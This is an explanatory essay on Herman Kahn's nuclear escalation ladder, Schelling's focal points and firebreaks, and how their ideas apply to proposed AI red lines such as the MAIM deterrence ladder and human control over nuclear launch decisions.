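# Herman Kahn's escalation thresholds and firebreaks as models for AI red lines

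## What was Kahn's escalation ladder, and where did he place its thresholds?

Herman Kahn's escalation ladder is a list of 44 increasingly severe steps in a conflict between two nuclear powers, from a diplomatic quarrel that neither side takes quite seriously to a nation firing its whole arsenal. Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, called the steps rungs and marked six boundaries between groups of rungs, which he called thresholds. He published the ladder in 1965 in *On Escalation: Metaphors and Scenarios*, and writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed its vocabulary for proposals about limits on AI.

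Kahn (1922–1983) trained as a physicist and in 1947 joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, where he worked on weapons design before turning to strategy. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him notorious for arguing that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. The next year he co-founded another think tank, the Hudson Institute. In the 1960 book, according to the British magazine Prospect, Kahn still wrote that governments would probably fail to control escalation. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles on the island, and both stepped back. This suggested that governments might be able to manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. In *On Escalation*, Kahn set out what the steps might be, using material from his briefings to military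 and civilian experts.

Kahn published a shorter ladder of 16 steps in 1962, which Davis and Stan (1984) reprint in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, a RAND study. "All-out" war takes up one step on that ladder. The equivalent part of the 1965 ladder has thirteen rungs, so much of what Kahn added divides up what most people regarded as a single catastrophe.

### Escalation as a competition in risk-taking

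Davis and Stan explain that by the early 1960s strategists used the word "escalation" in two ways. It could mean that a state deliberately raised the stakes to make its opponent give way, or that two states ended up in an ever larger war that neither had chosen. Kahn's definition, "an increase in the level of conflict in international crisis situations", covers both.

Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of extracts from Kahn's books, quotes his description of a typical escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". Each side is using only part of its strength, and either could usually win by putting in more, provided that the other did not match the increase. Kahn thought that governments hold back mainly because they fear the other side will react, or overreact, rather than because of the cost of the extra effort, which may well be affordable.

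A government can also exploit that fear. If it can bear the risk a little longer than its opponent, it may get its way without a fight, and Kahn warned that a government which wants a settlement free of all risk will probably get a bad bargain. A July 1965 review of the book in The New York Review of Books compared this to "chicken", the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Kahn knew the comparison, and the review quotes him warning that governments might play chicken once too often and that even slow, rung-by-rung escalation is a dangerous strategy.

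### The rungs and the thresholds

If escalation is a kind of bargaining, each side needs some idea of how far it has gone. According to Echevarria (2021), in *Herman Kahn and Escalation*, Kahn tried to counter this uncertainty by arguing that escalation passes through systematic stages. The names and numbers here follow the chart that Davis and Stan reproduce from Kahn's book.

| Rungs | Group | Example rungs | Threshold at the top of the group |
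|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Ostensible crisis (1); solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force (5); dramatic military confrontations (9) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12); nuclear "ultimatums" (16) | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, exemplary (21) | Central sanctuary |
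| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26); reciprocal reprisals (31) | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Formal declaration of "general" war (32); unmodified counterforce attack (38) | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Slow-motion countercity war (39); spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

The ladder's seven groups have six boundaries between them. *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract* (Rosenblatt, 1965), a review published the same year as Kahn's book, also gives six thresholds, although Prospect counts seven.

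A hobby wiki, Baloogan Campaign's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, carries what appear to be Kahn's own descriptions of the rungs, which can be illustrated with an invented crisis. Two nuclear powers, East and West, quarrel over a port in a small country between them. West demands that East withdraw its military advisers and hints at grave consequences, which nobody quite believes (rung 1). West then cancels a trade agreement (rung 2), and its legislature passes a solemn resolution (rung 3). Both governments have a reason to stop there and not rock the boat, since even a small crisis between nuclear powers might run out of control.

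West crosses the first threshold when it commits itself publicly to a position it cannot easily retreat from (rung 4). It then sends a fleet to the port (rung 5) and calls up some reserves (rung 6). West is now coercing East, and an officer's mistake could start the shooting. If the two fleets meet and each waits for the other to turn away, the crisis has reached rung 9, where The New York Review of Books placed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

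The second threshold is a change in what people believe. At first, few people in East or West believe that anyone will fire nuclear weapons. Then East breaks off diplomatic relations in a deliberately provocative way (rung 10), West puts its bombers and missiles on full alert (rung 11), and many people, including most of those in charge, start to think that a nuclear war might really happen. Kahn allowed a great deal of violence between this threshold and the next. The two armies can fight a large conventional war over the port, with heavy casualties (rung 12), and one side can move a fifth of its population out of the cities (rung 17).

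West crosses the third threshold when it explodes a small nuclear weapon over East's troops outside the port and announces the strike (rung 21). Kahn called this rung "exemplary" because the strike serves mainly as a warning and a bargaining move, and its effect on the troops is secondary. Both sides are now in what Kahn called a bizarre crisis, using nuclear weapons sparingly and in a third country.

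East replies with a nuclear explosion over an empty desert inside West's own territory (rung 26). The blast kills nobody, but Kahn put it fourteen rungs above the conventional battle because East has entered the central sanctuary, the homelands of the main powers, which both had treated as off limits while they fought elsewhere. A less damaging act can rank higher on the ladder because a threshold marks a change in the kind of conflict.

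After some rounds of reprisal, West formally declares general war (rung 32), and the two sides pass the central war threshold. The declaration need not come with a large attack. Kahn had in mind the "phony war" at the start of the Second World War, when months of near-quiet followed the declarations. Until now each strike on a homeland was an example of what might follow, but commanders can now draw on all the nation's resources to destroy the enemy's missiles, bombers and submarines, in what strategists call counterforce attacks. In this group of rungs the attackers do not aim at civilians, and in most of the rungs they accept some military disadvantage to spare civilian lives.

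One side crosses the last threshold when it attacks a city as a target in itself. East and West may then destroy each other's cities one at a time (rung 39), or they may lose all control (rung 44). Kahn wrote that at rung 44 "all the buttons are pressed" and the decision-makers go home, if they still have homes.

### Why "barely nuclear war" sits below the nuclear threshold

Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", looks misplaced because it lies six rungs below the first one past the no-nuclear-use threshold. Its position implies that a nuclear weapon can go off without anyone having crossed that threshold.

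Kahn's reason was that the line concerns open and deliberate use. *Managing Crises in the Information Age*, a 2022 Georgetown Security Studies Review article that applies the ladder to the war in Ukraine, gives his description of rung 15 as "accidental or unauthorized" use. Suppose that during the battle for the port one of East's submarines fires a nuclear torpedo against orders, and East says at once that this was a mistake. West has lost a ship, but East has not claimed a right to fight with nuclear weapons, so West can respond as though the rule still stood. In the passage Prospect quotes, Kahn expected that governments would "presumably" accept such an event as an accident or limited episode. The wiki has the same passage and extends the point to rungs 18 and 19, where even a nuclear show of force or a small "justifiable" strike on military targets might pass as something less than serious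 nuclear warfare. Rung 21, by contrast, would be the first "unmistakably deliberate" use since 1945.

So the position of the line depends on how the two governments interpret an event, and detecting an explosion would not settle it. This makes deception possible. The wiki's description of rung 15 includes a government using a weapon on purpose and trying to make it look unintentional. The Georgetown article describes a similar possibility in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia accused the Ukrainians of preparing a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, and Russia could have set one off itself and blamed them.

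### What Kahn claimed for the ladder

Wohlstetter quotes Kahn calling the ladder "a methodological device" that lists the options open to a strategist in a two-sided confrontation. Kahn thought its most important lesson was that many fairly continuous paths run between a low-level crisis and an all-out war, and that nobody has to follow any of them to the end. He also called it a scenario generator, a way to invent plausible sequences of events and think them through beforehand. He did not present it as a forecast.

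Kahn's ladder lays out the steps between a crisis and nuclear war, which he thought analysts had neglected. *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a Hudson Institute report that Kahn edited (1963), recalls some more or less formal polls of American analysts on how a thermonuclear war was most likely to begin. The top three answers all started from a very tense crisis. Yet in the 1950s about 90 per cent of professional attention had gone to the fifth-ranked answer, a calculated Soviet attack out of a normal situation. Rosenblatt thought the ladder's main purpose was to clarify the choices on the middle rungs, where large conventional forces are already in use amid nuclear threats.

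The image of a ladder suggests that one climbs a rung at a time, and Davis and Stan criticized it for this. They also pointed out that the chart has no mechanism for moving from one rung to the next, and that it measures only the level of violence, so a war's spread to new regions hardly registers. Kahn anticipated some of these criticisms. He did not insist that his order of rungs was the only correct one, and he gave a chapter of the book to the metaphor's defects. The war in Ukraine supports his caution about the order. The Georgetown article notes that Ukraine broke off relations with Russia (rung 10) on the day Russia invaded (rung 12), and that other rungs came late or not at all.

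Kahn also compared conflict to a seven-floor department store with an elevator, an image that emphasizes the thresholds. Each floor has a range of goods, some more expensive than others, and a government can shop around on its own floor or ride up to the next. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, gave Prospect a modern example. He said more air sorties over Ukraine would be "not really escalation", but a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside the country would take the war to a new level.

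In an early objection, Rosenblatt wrote in November 1965 that the United States was already playing Kahn's game in Vietnam. It had set itself thresholds, such as not bombing North Vietnamese population centres, and was raising the violence in small steps to force its opponent to negotiate. The opponent did not negotiate, and apparently was "not using a similar conceptual scheme". This counts against the ladder as a method of coercion more than as a list of options. But it also shows that the thresholds can guide two sides only if both see the same ones.

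### Threshold, red line, tripwire, capability threshold

A threshold in Kahn's sense is a boundary between groups of rungs that both sides notice when someone crosses it. It doesn't have to be announced, and crossing it carries no particular penalty. Any restraint it creates depends on how clearly it stands out.

A red line is a declared limit. Whoever draws it either forbids crossing it or promises a serious response if it is crossed. Britain's Cold War position came close to one. Kevin Tebbit, a former top official at the Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that Britain would answer a conventional attack in kind, but reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if NATO territory was in danger of being overrun. A government can declare a red line along a threshold that everybody already recognises, or draw one where nobody would otherwise have noticed a boundary, in which case the line depends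 entirely on the declaration.

A tripwire is an observable event that someone has chosen in advance to trigger a response. The event may be quite minor, and it can fall in the middle of one of Kahn's groups as easily as at the edge. Kahn's best-known thought experiment, the Doomsday Machine, is an extreme example. As Wohlstetter summarises it from the 1960 book, the machine would destroy the world automatically if an adversary committed certain provocations.

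A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon unless it has stronger protections. As with a red line, someone states the threshold and attaches a consequence to crossing it. Kahn's adversaries cross thresholds by doing something to each other in view of each other, and a boundary neither could see would be useless to them. But an AI system can pass a capability threshold during training, inside one company, before anyone has run the test that would reveal it.

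## Why would such a threshold hold, and when does it give way?

No court enforces a threshold in war, and two warring governments may hardly be able to talk. The best-known explanation of why they might stop at a threshold anyway comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy at the same time as Kahn. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling treated most conflicts as bargaining, because what each side can get depends on what the other decides, and both have something to lose if they fight to the end.

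### Stopping where the other side expects you to stop

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Each would accept somewhat less than half rather than walk away, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a logical reason to stop conceding at any particular point. Schelling argued that they settle on the outcome both recognize as obvious, which strategists now call a focal point. An even split is fair, but fairness isn't the only reason people choose it. In Schelling's small, informal experiments, people who had to choose without communicating often picked the same answer.

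The same reasoning applies to where a negotiator can hold firm. Schelling argued for such stopping points by asking, "If not here, where?" Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold there, but if he drops to 49 the other side will assume he will keep sliding. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river because the enemy expects them to.

Schelling thought limits in war work this way too, because enemies mostly propose them by what they do. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a long set of blog excerpts from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), includes his best-known illustration. Either side can guess the rule "no nuclears" and follow it, but "some nuclears" raises the question of how many: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A limit by target or by need has the same problem, because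 someone must decide how close to a village is too close, or how desperate is desperate enough. He also used the example of poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. A rule such as "gas only on soldiers" might have been fairer to one side or the other, but "no gas" was the only rule they could expect to reach without discussing it.

In "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling answered the argument that a small nuclear weapon is just another kind of artillery. He accepted that nuclear weapons now came in almost any size. But he argued that this made the line between using no nuclear weapons and using any more important, because a smooth range of sizes has no other natural break. A RAND paper by Schelling, which the Online Books Page dates to 1959, has the same title as the appendix.

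Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who wrote something other than a simple, all-or-nothing limit would match few of the others. He did not claim that the exercise proved which limits would hold in a war.

### The Yalu River

In the Korean War of 1950–53, American aircraft bombed North Korea but not the Chinese airbases across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from Manchuria. Schelling called this boundary "doubly distinctive" because it is both a river and a national border. China had no comparable line farther in. If American forces had gone ten miles past the river, the Chinese could not have told whether the Americans meant to stop at twenty.

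The Chinese also took trouble to follow the rules. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled an understanding that Chinese bombing raids would start from North Korea. Aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their targets. This makes little military sense unless the Chinese believed that the Americans were observing a rule about where attacks came from and wanted them to keep observing it.

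Yet Chinese troops had crossed the same river in large numbers in late 1950. Schelling thought they came mainly to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, not in response to a broken rule. A clear line can limit a war, but it may not stop a government that thinks not crossing would be worse.

### The firebreak

In the extracts from *On Escalation* that Wohlstetter collected, Kahn quotes Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, on the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Enthoven compared it to a firebreak, a strip that foresters clear so that a fire has nothing to burn there. He called it a "recognizable, qualitative distinction" that both sides in a war could see and settle on "if they want to". That condition matters because having a recognizable place to stop does not make either government want to stop.

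Kahn accepted that other recognisable limits exist, but he thought that once a war had started, none was at once as clear, as well supported by convention and emotion, as low on the scale of violence and, perhaps most important, as easy to define as the nuclear line. Schelling's argument implies a further condition, that no other line nearby should look equally plausible. These conditions form a checklist for any proposed threshold, including one for AI. The table applies it to the nuclear line and to the Yalu as a limit on American bombing.

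| Property | Question to ask | No nuclear use | No bombing across the Yalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Would both sides notice a crossing? | Yes, though an accident could leave doubt about intent | Yes, though a stray aircraft could leave doubt |
| Backed by convention | Do people already treat it as a limit? | Yes, increasingly since 1945 | Yes, as a national border |
| Backed by emotion | Would a crossing shock people? | Yes, almost everywhere | Yes, above all in China |
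| Low on the scale of violence | Does it come before most of the possible damage? | Yes, since even the smallest weapon counts | Partly, since a large war was already going on beside it |
| Easily defined | Can a government state it in a few words? | Yes: none | Yes: not past the river |
| Without a rival | Is every other line nearby less obvious? | Yes | Yes |

### Getting past a line in small steps

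An opponent can gradually wear away a limit that is a matter of degree. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name of this method to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party "like slices of salami".

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, uses the example of a child to show how small steps can erode a limit. The child's parents forbid him to go in the water, so he sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up and wades about a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A government can do the same by sending an aircraft over a border. If anyone objects, it says the pilot made a mistake, and if nobody does, it sends another.

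An invented example shows why this can work. Crossing a line is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the chance of a response multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a state values something at 40, and a response would do it harm of 100 on the same scale. If the state takes all of it openly, the chance of a response is 90 per cent. The expected loss is then 90, which is more than the gain of 40, so crossing the line is not worthwhile.

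Now suppose the state takes the prize in twenty steps, each worth 2 and each carrying a 1 per cent chance of the same response. The expected loss from each step is 1, so every step is worth taking. The chance of provoking a response at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, which is a fifth of the earlier risk for the same total prize of 40.

The example favours the intruder by assuming that the defender never becomes less patient. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had made this mistake in Cuba, where it kept adding to its provocations although American patience was limited. If the chance of a response rises above 2 per cent a step, no step is worth taking, so the defender can deter the intruder while letting most steps go by. Schelling recommended something similar, a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable". But it is hard to make an opponent believe that anyone would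 inflict a loss of 100 over a step worth 2.

An all-or-nothing line can't be crossed in small steps, since nobody can set off a tenth of a nuclear explosion. Someone who wants to get past it has to blur the categories it separates. Schelling's lecture, drawing on a history by McGeorge Bundy, describes how John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, tried to do this. In 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that the government should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Bundy suggests that when officials discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Dulles also wanted to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

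Opponents of the neutron bomb feared the same result for a different reason. The bomb was designed to kill by radiation, with comparatively little blast, and they argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon. Others objected to digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, because the world might get used to nuclear explosions. Schelling had already listed "nuclear dynamite" for earth-moving in 1960 among the ways a government could deliberately erode the distinction.

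### After the first use

Kahn believed that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold too much for it to remain a strong barrier in an intense dispute. He thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely to come with the second, third or later use than with the first. He expected governments with reliable control of their forces to be extraordinarily cautious right after a first exchange. Schelling was more pessimistic in 1960, writing that the main inhibition might disappear with the first use.

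Kahn and Schelling agreed that a broken threshold would be hard to restore. Kahn pointed out that the world has no legislature to set new rules, and that governments can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it, so each side should try to preserve whatever thresholds exist. By 2005 Schelling was less certain. Another use of nuclear weapons might renew the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the inhibition against using them, or it might make them look effective, especially if the attacker had used them only on military targets.

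*On Escalation* also contains arguments against the nuclear threshold. Kahn warned that the longer the West refused to think seriously about using nuclear weapons, the more likely its nuclear forces were to develop weaknesses that might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first. He also set out the case that the world would be stable after someone had used nuclear weapons effectively to punish an aggressor, because others would learn from the example, even though nuclear weapons would then spread faster. Brodie's RAND memorandum *Escalation and Nuclear Option* made the related claim that using or threatening to use tactical nuclear weapons may often check the growth of a war.

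The warning about weak forces is a reason to maintain those forces, which a government can do while leaving the threshold in place. The case for punitive use is harder to answer, but it depends on what other governments would learn from it. They might conclude that aggressors get punished or that nuclear weapons are usable, and a single explosion would support either conclusion. Kahn himself thought that if fears of an arms race were justified, an American decision to breach the threshold for convenience would be "extremely shortsighted and imprudent".

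### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

Non-use since Nagasaki is consistent with a working firebreak, but also with governments simply fearing retaliation. Schelling accepted fear of retaliation as the explanation for the United States and the Soviet Union, which could each have destroyed the other. In his other cases the enemy had no nuclear weapons, yet the United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it lost. Schelling could not recall any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use them there.

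Fear of a third country could explain some of this. China was an ally of the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Schelling wrote that the violence both blocs held in reserve hung over the fighting in Korea. The explanation is much less convincing for Afghanistan.

Moral revulsion, which Schelling acknowledged as a political fact in 1960, could also explain why a threshold holds. In principle, it differs from a focal point because someone with a moral objection would hold back whatever the enemy did. The history of gas suggests that morality was not enough. Some of the governments that kept gas off the battlefields of Europe had few scruples otherwise, and Schelling thought they held back because the other side could reply in kind. Japan did use gas against Chinese forces, which could not retaliate with it. This suggests that fear of retaliation explains the restraint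 better than either morality or the simplicity of "no gas".

A tradition of restraint also cannot be the reason the restraint began. In 1950, when American and South Korean troops were close to defeat around the port of Pusan, the United States did not use nuclear weapons. Schelling did not remember anyone in Washington worrying about spoiling a tradition of non-use, which hardly existed yet. Other reasons must have been sufficient at first, and the convention developed from there. By 1964 President Johnson could cite "19 peril-filled years" of restraint as a reason for more.

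Perhaps the best evidence that both sides saw the same line between conventional and nuclear war is their military spending. In the 1960s the official Soviet position was that any war in Europe would be nuclear. Yet the Soviet Union paid for large numbers of aircraft able to carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. Schelling read this as a tacit admission that both sides could fight without nuclear weapons and wanted to be able to.

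### Attacks on homelands

The central sanctuary threshold has held less well. Schelling thought the borders of the United States and the Soviet Union were widely accepted as an "ultimate threshold". Since 2022 Ukraine has attacked Russian territory many times. It sent troops into the Kursk region in August 2024 and hit strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia in June 2025. From November 2024 it also fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia, after Washington loosened its restrictions in stages. Russia issued threats and revised its published nuclear doctrine but did not use a nuclear weapon.

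On a strict reading the sanctuary survived, since it concerns attacks by the main powers on each other and no NATO force openly attacked Russia. NATO governments observed a line between sending weapons and sending soldiers to fight. Schelling described this line in 2005, when he said that a single company of American infantry would seem a greater act of participation in a war than $5 billion worth of supplies. But Russian soil was not off limits, and the gradual loosening of the restrictions resembles salami tactics.

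The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to fit on the ladder, because both countries have nuclear weapons and each attacked the other's territory directly. India struck sites in Pakistan's Punjab province as well as in Pakistani-held Kashmir. Both sides then attacked air bases, and a ceasefire followed after four days. Kahn's ladder places the central sanctuary threshold above the one for nuclear use, yet both countries crossed it without using nuclear weapons. Going by the checklist, this may be because an attack on a homeland is partly a matter of degree, ranging from one drone to an invasion, while nuclear use is not.

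The firebreak held in both conflicts, though the one between India and Pakistan was a fairly mild test. Schelling had feared that one of those two countries might face a military emergency that invited "some limited experiment" with nuclear weapons, but four days of strikes did not bring either country to that point.

### The ladder as a theory of war

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. If only one side sees the threshold, the other can cross it unknowingly, and the ladder does not protect against this. The study calls this inadvertent escalation and distinguishes it from deliberate and accidental escalation.

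War games suggest that the danger of escalation varies a good deal. A participant in early crisis games told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the organisers expected quick nuclear escalation but that the players rarely got close to it. In a 2004 US Air Force game, however, escalation ran out of control and surprised both the players and the people running it, which prompted the RAND study.

Critics also object that wars do not escalate along a single scale. Schelling's classification of conflicts of his time supports them. He described Korea as a battlefield war, Berlin and Cuba as contests in risk-taking, and the bombing of North Vietnam as the use of pain to coerce. A government could move from one kind to another without going up or down. Kahn defended the ladder as a list of options, not a forecast. That makes it usable for planning, but a list without a fixed order predicts very little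 about how a war will go.

This account of thresholds also relies on rational choice. Schelling admitted in 1960 that a theory built on conscious calculation might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. Costlow (2024) argues in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* that adversaries differ in their values, goals and appetite for risk, so no single guide to encouraging restraint can work for all of them.

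Defenders can reply that a focal point requires much less than perfect rationality. Leaders only have to notice the line and believe the other side has noticed it too. Schelling expected even officials who thought it sentimental folly to treat nuclear weapons as different to catch their breath when the first one went off.

People can also learn what to expect. Kahn used to ask his audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. He recalled that around 1960, overwhelming majorities would have chosen a large or all-out response without further communication with Moscow. By 1965, almost everyone said the president should get on the Hot Line. Kahn attributed the change to five years of public discussion, including novels and films. If expectations can shift that far in five years, the thresholds that depend on them can weaken just as fast.

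## How have ladders and firebreaks been used in proposals between states about AI?

The most developed escalation ladder for AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal about deterrence between great powers by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before the rival could finish it. In their view, a rival that kept control of such a system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

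### A ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance how far they would go, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Their example ladder has five steps.

| Step | What a state might do | Boundary at the top of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings | Covert sabotage |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, quietly degrade its training, make chips fail more often | Overt sabotage |
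| Overt cyberattack | Attack datacenters or their power plants, delete code | Kinetic |
| Physical attack | Strike datacenters or their power plants | Broader hostilities |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many datacenters, threaten assets unrelated to AI | None |

The paper cites Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in a remark about "thinking about the unthinkable", but its bibliography doesn't include *On Escalation* or anything by Schelling. Kahn's ladder contains moves by both sides, and its thresholds are places where either might stop, whereas the MAIM ladder ranks what one state may do to another that has gone too far. The MAIM ladder doesn't include the bid for superintelligence that would provoke the sabotage.

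The kinetic threshold comes closest to one of Kahn's, because both sides would notice a move from cyberattacks to missiles. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, Delaney points out that states already tolerate cyberattacks, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Kahn would have ranked such a strike high, since it would cross his central sanctuary threshold. Above that point the MAIM ladder overlaps with Kahn's, because Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high over the United States to destroy electronics.

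In the same paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend putting large datacenters far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This recommendation is closer to Kahn's thinking, because a government could then attack a datacenter without hitting a city, and so without crossing Kahn's city targeting threshold.

### What would trigger the sabotage?

The main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The paper's example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Hendrycks called a recursion "an example red line" in a post on X quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

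MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours stopping the development of advanced AI. Its essay sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor the line, communicate it clearly, and have both the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the possible gain, and the threatened state must respond to such incentives.

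MIRI thinks the main problem with MAIM is its red line. Each generation of AI systems speeds up AI research a little more, so progress towards a recursion is smooth. Suppose a company first lets its AI systems write the code for experiments, then choose the experiments, and finally act on the results without waiting for a person. Each change is small, and none has to look like the start of a recursion. This has the same effect as salami tactics, even if the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

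Drawing the red line earlier would cover too much other work. A model built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and after training, developers can add abilities they did not foresee. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that by July 2026 leading technologists were warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". If people in the field can say only that they may be close, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to know more precisely.

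AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it. It might also miss a real breakthrough that came from a better algorithm, because satellites can't detect one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than competing American models. Closer spying would help, but it could also expose the rival's secrets, so the rival has good reason to resist it.

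Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also doubts that sabotage would achieve enough. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI would rather draw red lines around advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, which outsiders can monitor more easily. These lines come well before the danger, but they would also delay some of AI's benefits.

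### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as an example. But governments could start with a rough line and sharpen it through talks, and later through inspections. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, the same inspections could support an earlier one. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

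Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal is very different from Schelling's idea of a focal point. A focal point such as the Yalu is already visible to both sides, so enemies can settle on it without communication or trust. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to talk until they agree on a line that nobody would otherwise recognise. That may be possible, but it is ordinary arms control, which requires both communication and trust.

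Kahn also relied on fear of an overreaction, but the cyberattack example is easier than the AI case. A state knows when it has attacked a power grid, while a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI every month may not know that it has crossed a threshold.

Sabotage also fails as a warning if the target mistakes it for an accident. The original paper recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, which gives the attacker cover, but this means a company may blame a bug for its failed run. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who was responsible. That may be true of sabotage in general, but a rival can't learn where a particular line is from an attack it doesn't recognize.

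Delaney roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will happen, by multiplying three probabilities. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The figures are his personal judgement, but they show how much MAIM depends on Chinese and American leaders seeing the situation as its proponents do.

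### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch

The most literal borrowing from Kahn concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in his July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind.

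A line against letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons has several advantages. A government can state it in a few words, and most people would be horrified to learn that a computer had started a nuclear war. Governments may also give up little by keeping to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. But other governments could not easily tell if the line had been crossed. The whole world would know about a nuclear explosion, whereas a change to the software in a command bunker would be secret.

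It is also not entirely clear what it means for a human to decide. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a reported attack. One AI system has used radar and satellite data to classify the attack as real, and another has drawn up three possible responses. The president makes the decision by picking one, but software has determined what the president believes and what the options are. Kimball adds that people under stress tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Part of this is already happening. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was integral to its data analysis.

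Some governments have promised more than control of the final decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The State Department used the same words in its 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but the current version leaves them out. The United States used similar language in a 2026 report to the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even this wording doesn't specify how much of an AI system's assessment an officer must understand before passing it on.

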